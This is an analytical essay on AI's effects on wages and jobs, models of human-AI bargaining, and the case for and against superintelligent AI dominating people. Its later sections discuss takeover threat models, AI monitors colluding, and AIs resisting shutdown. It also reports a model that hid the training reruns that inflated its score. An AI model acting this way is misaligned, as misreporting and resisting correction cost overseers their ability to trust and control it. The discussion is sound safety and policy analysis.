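Smith replies that AI's opportunity cost, the value of the best other use for it, will keep rising. A richer society spends more, which makes AI's best uses more valuable. If the average income were $10 million, people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to the essay, objects that the argument depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from today's. Smith's reply holds only if valuable new uses for AI appear at least as fast as new chips, and the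 principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that.

Smith also makes an exception for energy, which people and AI both need. If companies could turn energy into computing power with no other bottleneck, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human care they required had become more valuable for other uses.

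Smith thinks other bottlenecks will probably prevent this, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. Smith also thinks governments would step in if those bottlenecks did not prevent it. Smith's 2026 repost of the essay presents it as a case for some legal limit on data centres. People's jobs may therefore depend on how well people compete for land and energy.

### What happens to wages as AI does more

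In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as AI takes over more work. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. At first this makes people's remaining work more valuable, much as faster laboratory tests let a nurse help more patients. But people also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which pushes wages down.

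In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital (machines, buildings and computers) as labour, and different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Their formula gives these results, relative to an economy with no automation:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
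| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Wages rise as machines take over most tasks, then fall by 85 per cent as machines take over another eight per cent. Output barely changes in this last stage, so the economy looks healthy while workers lose nearly all their earlier gains.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, companies would invest in more machines, and those machines would need people for whatever tasks remained. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

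| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of people's remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

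Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, even though people always have some tasks that machines can't do. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers the end of this process, when AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Some work, probably including energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Other work, perhaps including live performance, may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

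In both cases, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero, but their share of national income approaches zero. If the economy had 99 times as much computing power as it would need to replace every worker, wages could make up at most 1 per cent of income. Nearly everything else would go to the owners of computers.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and live as they used to. This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the pre-AGI economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing power at all. That economy corresponds to the top row of the first table, where the wage is 1, so the wage could fall from 6.7 to 1 without dropping below its pre-AGI level. The workers would need land and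 energy for their zone, and Restrepo admits that the argument fails if those are scarce.

When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, the model supports Smith's view a little more. Better technology then raises the value of everyone's work, so wages keep growing, though more slowly than the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives workers another reason for hope. Machines often need far more computation for movement and perception than for mathematics, so plumbers may be safer from automation than economists. If automating essential physical work continues to take enough computation, people will keep doing that work and earning a positive share of income.

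### The labour market in 2026

By December 2026, AI seemed to be affecting a few kinds of work, but US employment had not collapsed. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October. Marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology were among the fields most affected. The total averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than a million people a month for all reasons.

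HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. The new jobs don't offset the layoffs, because few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians, and the building work ends once a data centre is finished.

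The layoff count is also a poor measure of how many jobs AI has taken. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) describes the layoffs as announced cuts, and companies don't always carry out the cuts they announce. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, adds that the bank has not shown how it counts them. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. The count also misses people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

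Those missing hires may matter more. Faisal cites an August 2026 Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. By contrast, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over are suffering most, as finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

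None of this can yet distinguish AI being integrated into people's work from AI competing with them. Suppose a company has ten customer-service staff, and an AI assistant lets each of them handle twice as many complaints. If complaints double, all ten keep their jobs and AI looks like a useful tool. If complaints stay the same, five people lose their jobs, although the software and the way people use it are identical. In that case, AI has competed with the five who left while remaining part of the work of the five who stayed.

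To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same occupations over time and compare employment, pay and output with what would have happened without AI. A national unemployment rate doesn't provide that comparison. A healthy labour market doesn't rule out a later collapse either, because wages in Korinek and Suh's example are highest just before they fall. The timing could also depend on the business cycle. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation.

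### Could AI start competing for itself?

So far, people have owned AI systems and chosen how to use them. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems could come to pursue resources and influence even if nobody wanted them to. Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever systems differ from each other, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some features help systems spread more than others.

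AI plausibly meets all these conditions, since companies make many models, build new ones from old ones and copy what succeeds. The more doubtful premise is that selfish features will spread. Hendrycks expects them to, because companies and armies are under pressure to use whatever works. If an agent wins more business by misleading regulators or holding on to more computing power than it needs, rival companies may feel they have to use similar agents.

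A serious objection is that developers and customers select which AI systems spread, since no AI today spreads widely without people choosing to run it. A company can retire a model that cheats, and its customers can leave. Farmers have similarly bred sheepdogs for centuries without producing dogs that compete with them for control.

But selection by people is a much weaker safeguard when good behaviour is hard to observe. A farmer notices when a dog bites a sheep, while a manager may see only the AI agent's report. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, one model's report left out the repeated training runs that had inflated its score. A customer who compared only the scores might have chosen that model over an honest one.

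### A bargain between people and AI

Even an AI that pursued its own goals might treat people well if it needed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a model in which humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. "Mutualism" is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. The model has these parts:

- **x** is the share of resources that people get. The AI gets the rest.
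- **s** is how productive resources are in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it.
- **The human payoff** is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, people had all the resources, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.
- **κ** is the AI's capability, meaning how much it produces towards its own goal from each unit of resources.
- **θ** is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can do nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
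- **α** is its alignment, the weight that its goals give to the human payoff. At 0 it gives people resources only when that helps its own production.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. Suppose also that sustaining human labour and institutions takes a 0.3 share of resources, and that the AI has a capability of 100 and no alignment. The AI can either give people at least 0.3 of the resources and work at full productivity, or keep them all and work at a fraction θ of full productivity.

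| AI independence (θ) | AI's output if it keeps everything | AI's output if it gives people 0.3 | Shares for people that benefit both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | From 0.3 to just under 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 70 | From 0.3 to just under 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | None |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | None |

Exchange alone can make both sides better off only while independence (θ) is below 0.7. Mohseni's general condition is that θ must be less than 1 minus the larger of two shares: the share that sustains human work and the share that restores people's old position. This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because an AI ten times as capable would produce ten times as much in both output columns, and the comparison between them would stay the same.

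### Better than before, or better than a breakdown?

Below that limit, a bargain could leave people better off than they were before AI, but they may not get such a bargain. Bargaining only guarantees them at least what they would have if the talks failed. Suppose people's position before AI was worth 100, and a breakdown would reduce it to 50 because the AI would take some of their land and energy. They should accept an offer of 60 because it is better than a breakdown, even though it leaves them much worse off than before AI.

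In one of Mohseni's own examples, people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, but the AI has to leave them only a twentieth to keep them working. If a breakdown would leave people with half their former payoff, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could push them down to about half, even while it depended on them completely. This would not happen in the example with 0.3, because to keep people working the AI would have to give them more than the quarter they need to be as well off as before.

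People have a second kind of leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI. In the earlier example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of a fully independent AI's potential output. Being able to destroy 30 units would be enough against an AI that produces 100, but negligible against one that produces 10,000.

When people have no leverage, their position depends on the AI's alignment. For a fully independent AI, and with resources still four times as productive in human hands, Mohseni's formulas give these requirements:

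| AI capability (κ) | Least alignment that could be enough under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The exact numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, so the trend matters more than any particular value. A more capable AI gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it must put more weight on their welfare. The trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning it can always use more resources. If extra resources stopped being useful to it at some point, much less alignment might be enough.

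Alignment also has to survive the kind of selection Hendrycks described. Suppose aligned AIs leave people a quarter of the resources, misaligned AIs leave nothing, and AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 40 per cent of the misaligned AIs and take half their resources, the average penalty is 20 per cent, less than the 25 per cent that aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones spread faster. If monitors catch 60 per cent, the penalty is 30 per cent and the misaligned ones die out.

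Using the same AIs as monitors is risky. If misaligned AIs never report each other, the 60 per cent detection rate falls as they become more common, and they would take over once they made up more than about a sixth of the population. Mohseni counts retirement by developers and the loss of customers as penalties, so the model accounts for the objection that people do the selecting and shows how reliable that selection has to be.

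Some people may also lack leverage. If an AI can get the same help from several groups, they undercut each other until each receives only what a breakdown would leave it. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 per cent controls the computing power that the AI needs. The elite stays better off than before AI, even with no alignment, until independence reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off, even when independence is 0.5. The gap comes from two plausible assumptions, that the majority have less bargaining power and that they have more to lose from a conflict.

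### How much depends on the assumptions?

Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will gain bargaining power and become more independent, harder to hurt and more able to harm people. Independence is the most important of these. An AI could be brilliant at physics and still need people to mine copper, build chip factories and repair power lines. For AI to become fully independent, robots would have to take over that whole supply chain, and even then people might find new work that AI needed.

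Mohseni answers several objections:

| Objection | Mohseni's answer |
|---|---|
| Very unequal partners stay together in nature, such as cells and the mitochondria that power them. | The stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One microbe lost its mitochondria after it found another way to do their job. |
| Growth will make people very cheap to keep. | It will, but an independent AI with no alignment has no reason to pay even a small cost. |
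| An AI that doesn't need people can leave them alone. | People would then keep what they had. But an AI with insatiable goals would compete for their land, energy and materials. |
| Laws and institutions will protect people. | They will only while someone can enforce them. If another AI does the enforcing, its alignment matters instead. |

The third answer is the most debatable. If AI could get most of its resources from places where nobody lives, people might lose little. Mohseni concedes that mutualism could end without making people worse off than before. The model therefore supports the claim that usefulness is an unreliable protection more strongly than the claim that people will lose what they have.

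### Cooperation under shared rules

People could remain useful for a long time if AI's work needs human checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that the real bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification. Companies that deploy more agents than people can check may get work that looks valuable but damages the business. This fits Epoch's finding that models presented faulty experiments as discoveries. The need for human checking is a good reason to expect people and AI to depend on each other now, but a weaker reason to expect it in the long run, because AI may also get better at checking and the work might employ few people.

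*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism", in which people and AI both benefit and adapt to each other under shared rules. These rules would keep the arrangement fair and reversible and let people challenge decisions. In Chakraborty's simulations, cooperation under such rules is stable and involves almost no domination, whereas too little or too much governance produces worse results. However, the equations assume that governance is stabilising. The simulations show that effective rules would help, but not whether people could enforce them on a much more capable AI.

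The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more specific proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which Mohseni summarises. They would let AIs make contracts and own property. An AI that can own nothing has little to gain from keeping its promises. If it could earn money and rely on a court to make people pay what they owe, it could profit from years of trade, and it would lose future profits if it turned on its partners.

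Kolt describes how an AI agent doing market research might buy data from a supplier and sue if the data never arrived. AI currently lacks legal personhood, so the claim would belong to the company using the agent. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI could have such a claim of its own.

Rights of this kind would also make AI a more direct competitor. An AI with its own savings could outbid a family for land or pay lobbyists to change the law. Smith lists AI demanding ownership of its own means of production as one development to worry about, because the hopeful case for jobs depends on the profits from AI going to people.

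Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Trade can restrain an AI only while the AI expects to gain more from future trade than from taking what people have. Contract and property rights therefore look most useful for AIs that are capable enough to keep agreements but still depend on people for things such as chips and electricity.

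## Would superintelligent AI dominate people?

A superintelligence that needed nothing from people would have little reason to trade with them, but it might ignore them or look after them. Domination means that the AI makes the decisions, so the people it dominates could be dying, poor or very comfortable.

The usual argument that superintelligence leads to domination has five steps:

1. Some AI systems will become far more capable than people at almost everything, including planning, persuasion and engineering.
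2. At least one of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so that system will have a reason to seek power.
4. Its capability will let it take power, or keep power that people have already given it.
5. It will therefore be able to decide outcomes that matter to people whether or not they agree.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the third step in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. For example, an AI whose only goal was to prove as many theorems as possible could prove none if someone switched it off, more if it had more chips, and fewer if someone changed its goal to writing poems. It would therefore have reasons to avoid being shut down, to acquire computing power and to protect its goal, even though it wouldn't care about any of these for their own sake.

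A superintelligent AI could harm people without hating them or being conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say the main worry is that an AI would harm people as a by-product, for example by using resources they need. They quote Stephen Hawking, who compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

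### Do people set the goals?

According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said in a 2024 interview that AI will remain subservient to people however intelligent it becomes, because they set its goals.

People choose what to train AI for, and intelligence alone doesn't give an AI the goal of ruling them. But developers can't write a goal directly into a large neural network. They reward behaviour, and the reward only approximates what they want. If a hospital rewards a scheduling system for shortening the waiting list, the system may learn to drop patients who miss a phone call.

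Rendall and colleagues add that very different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system whose goal is to make patients well and one whose goal is a high score might both behave perfectly until the second finds another way to raise its score. Tests may not distinguish them, since advanced models can often recognise a test.

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is right and do it. Philosophers dispute whether all intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions. Even an AI that reached them might not act on them, just as many people commit fraud knowing that it is wrong.

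More practically, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but that are unsure what those preferences are. If someone tries to switch such a machine off, that is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want, so it has a reason to let them. This is a good aim, but it works only if developers can reliably give a machine that objective, and whether they can is in doubt.

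LeCun's claim therefore works better as a description of what developers are trying to do than as a prediction that they will succeed. Even if they succeed, the people who set the AI's goals could use it to dominate everyone else.

### Does almost every goal favour power?

Critics of the third step can accept that power is useful but deny that it is always worth seeking, because an AI that tries to seize power may fail and lose everything. Suppose an AI cares only about the number of paperclips it can expect to make. If a failed attempt would leave it unable to make any, it may expect to make more by not trying.

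| The AI's situation | Paperclips if it obeys the law | Paperclips if it seizes power | Chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has few legal options | 100 | 1,000 | Over 10% |
| It can own property and trade | 500 | 1,000 | Over 50% |
| It has few legal options and no use for more than 110 paperclips | 100 | 110 | Over 91% |

The second row illustrates a proposal from *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), which builds on Salib and Goldstein's work on legal rights for AI. An AI of roughly human ability would risk being deactivated if it stole or used violence. If it could own property and make contracts, it could buy or make paperclips openly. Barnett thinks the vast majority of unaligned AIs would then have no compelling reason to harm people.

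A commenter on the post replied that an AI could make even more paperclips if it both owned property and secretly broke the law whenever that helped. People rarely look hard for such opportunities because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and an AI may not share that desire.

Both have a point. Legal rights can raise the chance of success an AI needs for crime to be worthwhile, which could help a lot while AI is about as capable as people. But a superintelligence might be 99 per cent sure of success, which is enough to make crime worthwhile in every row of the table.

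The third row shows why limited goals are safer. An AI that is planning a wedding for 80 guests doesn't need a continent's resources. It could use more computing power to double-check the seating plan, but that would gain it almost nothing, and seizing power would put the wedding at risk. Open-ended goals are more dangerous, and many companies would like to give an AI an open-ended goal such as "increase our profits".

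The phrase "almost any goal" has another weakness. It refers to all the goals an AI could have, but developers don't choose goals at random. Training might reliably produce AIs that care about honesty or about deferring to people, even if such goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. We need to know which goals training produces, and we can't learn that by counting the possible ones. Barnett's argument has the same weakness, because it relies on most possible goals not involving theft for its own sake.

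Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all. Her conclusion still seems right. AIs with open-ended goals do face the pressure described in the third step, and how strongly a particular AI responds to it will depend on its training, its other options and its chance of success.

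### Less reason to harm us

According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If people only want to consume things, satisfying them will take a small share of a rich world's resources, which an AI with limited goals could easily spare.

Mohseni agrees about people who care only about consumption, but points out that people may also value being able to correct the AI. Correction can make the AI give up something it wants, so it would accept correction only if it cared about people at least a little.

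This reply is particularly important for domination, because Barnett's point is a much better argument against expecting extinction than against expecting domination. A superintelligence could give every family a house, a good doctor and long holidays, and ignore the result of every referendum. Nobody would be hungry or hurt, but people would no longer decide anything that affects the AI's goals.

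### Could the law protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than whether AI shares our values. People could then live on retirement income from what they own, and might do very well even as their relative position declined. If their share of the world's wealth fell from 100 to 5 per cent while total wealth grew a hundredfold, they would own five times as much as before.

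AIs might respect people's property because they need the same law for their dealings with each other. If one AI could take a pensioner's shares, every other AI might worry about its own property. But societies have often protected one group's property while taking another's. Settlers in North America used courts, deeds and contracts among themselves and still took Native American land.

Hanson's idea therefore depends on who enforces the law once AI is much more capable than any human court. An AI that is growing stronger also can't credibly promise to keep an agreement once it no longer has to, so Mohseni thinks any way of binding it is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage.

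### A decisive strategic advantage

The fourth step requires an AI to have the means to take or keep power. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to take complete control of the world. The actor could be an AI, a company or a government.

The speed of progress matters because it determines how much a lead is worth. Suppose one AI project is six months ahead of the next, and treat capability as a single number that doubles at a steady rate:

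| Time capability takes to double | How far ahead a six-month lead puts the first project |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times as capable |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A lead that hardly matters when AI improves slowly could be overwhelming when it improves quickly. This is why predictions of a sudden takeover usually rely on an intelligence explosion.

The number of rivals matters too. If capability doubled every month and four other projects were two weeks behind, the leader would be only 1.4 times as capable as each of them, and they could combine against it. Spies might also shrink the lead by stealing the leader's model.

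But rival AIs protect people only if some of them are on people's side. Several misaligned AIs could prevent each other from ruling alone and still agree to divide everything among themselves. In 1884, rival European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and they invited no African rulers.

Experts disagree about how large a lead would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence. Others reply that people speculating about such a contest are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason not to rely on Fearon's countermeasures,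 but it is not evidence that a perfect missile defence is physically possible.

An AI might be able to dominate people without defeating an army. If it already ran the power grid, the banks and the government payroll, people might be unable to switch it off without wrecking their own lives. Rendall and colleagues think it is a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, because it would have a strong incentive to stop them and could copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of it. They say the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent.

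This could make conflict more likely even if both sides would rather cooperate. People might attack early because they expect to become weaker, and the AI might attack early because it expects people to attack.

The five steps make domination a serious possibility rather than a certainty. It is most likely if one AI quickly gets far ahead and has open-ended goals, and its developers discover too late that those goals are not the ones they meant to give it.

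### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Mohseni summarises an argument made in 2025 by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, who call this process "gradual disempowerment". States, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. That reason disappears if AI does both instead.

This might happen through taxes. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 90 of them from people's wages and spending. If its workers became sick, uneducated or rebellious, the government would soon be in trouble. If AI companies then start paying another 900 units, people still pay their 90, but that is only 9 per cent of the total. When a town and a data centre both need water from the same river, the government has a new reason to side with the data centre.

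Similar changes could happen elsewhere at the same time. Companies would pay more attention to customers that were AI agents, and officials would take AI advice because it was usually better than human advice. People could lose influence through a series of sensible, popular decisions, without anyone choosing that outcome. Reversing the process would get harder every year, because any country or company that went back to human workers would fall behind those that didn't.

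Pensioners are a good objection to this argument because they show that institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. Most do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote and younger people care about them. But pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day and whose cooperation the state needs. We have no example of a state that kept serving its citizens for long when it needed none of them. Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest comparison, and they include both Norway and some brutal dictatorships. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people should strengthen such institutions before AI replaces most workers.

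### Domination by people who control AI

AI could also help a few people dominate the rest. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. A government with enough obedient AI would need far fewer of them. Gubrud expressed an early version of this fear when he wrote about an automated war machine.

If a dictator used superintelligent AI to control a population, a person would be dominating other people, with the AI as the instrument. Better alignment doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because an AI that perfectly shares the dictator's goals would never refuse an order to shoot people.

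Rendall and colleagues examine how such power might arise from a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence first. They describe three risks:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and the winner might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- **War.** A country that feared falling behind might attack first or let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.
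- **Loss of control.** Each side would have less time for safety research, and the winner could be an AI that neither country controls.

The third risk comes partly from the number of people making the decision, because the least cautious project can determine the outcome for everyone. If ten projects each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe to build, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

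Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that these dangers are a reason for the United States to race. In his view, a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its AI safe, and could stop an authoritarian rival from using superintelligence to rule forever. Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of permanent tyranny is reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

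They also doubt that China is racing yet, since they see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. If they are right, American talk of a race could start one. This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, though a government with a secret project would look much the same from outside.

### Neither route has to wait for superintelligence

These two routes to domination do not follow the order of the stage model:

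| Route | What AI would have to be able to do | Who would end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Defeat or outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it | The AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Do most jobs well and cheaply enough to replace people | Institutions that no longer depend on people |
| Domination by a small group | Replace the soldiers, police and officials who might disobey | Whoever gives the AI its orders |

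The second and third rows don't require a superintelligence. An AI as good as an ordinary tax inspector, police officer or drone pilot could do these jobs, and a collection of narrow systems might be enough for some of them. Domination could therefore come before ASI, or even before AGI under a strict definition.

The relationship stages can also occur in a different order, and some may never occur. A dictator's AI could help dominate a country while acting only on orders, so it would never have been very autonomous. Gradual disempowerment results from integration, as people build AI into one institution after another, and it does not require any AI to share human desires.

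### What evidence is there from present systems?

Evidence from today's AI can test parts of the argument that AI would take over. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment in the models the company had in July. Anthropic judged that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that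 Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's reassurance is mostly about the first and fourth of the five steps. The models probably could not have taken power even if they had wanted to. That is reassuring about July 2026, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, which by definition would not have this limitation. Anthropic itself says that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

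Evidence on the second step, the models' goals, is much weaker. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or merely taught it to do well on the tests. So we may know that a model is too weak to be dangerous without knowing whether it would be dangerous if it were stronger.

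### The warnings of November 2026

With so little direct evidence, people rely heavily on expert judgement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as people do now, and an ordinary person or even the US president could no more stop them than you or I could stop the US military. This is very close to domination, and Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

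Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, spoke at the same event. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now believes superintelligence is closer than he had ever thought and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared supervising it to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

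Hinton has elsewhere discussed one of those examples, a baby and its mother. The baby gets much of what it wants from someone far more capable because she cares about it, and Hinton thinks AI will replace us unless it cares about us in a similar way. A minister can also direct much cleverer scientists, but they need salaries, fear prison and share most of the minister's basic values. The general pattern Hinton describes is real, and the exceptions seem to depend on the more capable side caring about the less capable side, or on the less capable side having leverage.

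These warnings deserve attention because both men know the technology well. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He has little to gain by saying that about his own organisation. But expertise in building AI does not make someone reliable at forecasting events that have never happened, and there are no past takeovers to check a three-year forecast against.

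Other experts were worried before 2026, though their answers are hard to compare with Christiano's. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power may not get it, so these researchers were not necessarily predicting a takeover.

Christiano estimates separately the chance that an AI could overthrow a government and the chance that AI will take over. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one in three chance that, unless development slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for an actual takeover. The two estimates may assume different things about a slowdown, so dividing one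 by the other would not reliably give the chance that such an AI would take over. Still, even one of the most alarmed people in the field seems to think that an AI able to overthrow a government is considerably more likely next year than an AI takeover.

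## Could the sequence stop before superintelligence?

Christiano gives a one in three chance of an AI able to overthrow a government within a year, assuming that development does not slow down. It might slow down by itself if AI's abilities or their effects on the world level off. People might also decide to stop it.

AI's abilities and its effects could level off at different times. If developers ran out of data or money for better models, today's models would still get cheaper, and companies would spend years finding more uses for them. If models kept improving but hospitals and banks took decades to trust them, a superintelligence could exist long before it changed most people's lives.

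Nobody knows whether the technical obstacles to better models are temporary. Genewein and colleagues think that progress under current methods could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade or continue well beyond that. The argument that AI's effects will be slow does not depend on which of these happens.

### AI as a normal technology

The case that the sequence could stop before superintelligence comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They don't mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

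In a set of slides, Narayanan illustrates the steps an invention has to pass through before it changes an economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users experiment with it, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people change how they live or work because of it. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up the first step but may do little to speed up the others.

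Electricity is one precedent. It took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because the large gains came only when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line and retrained their workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital that has seen such a failure has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if its makers say it is highly intelligent.

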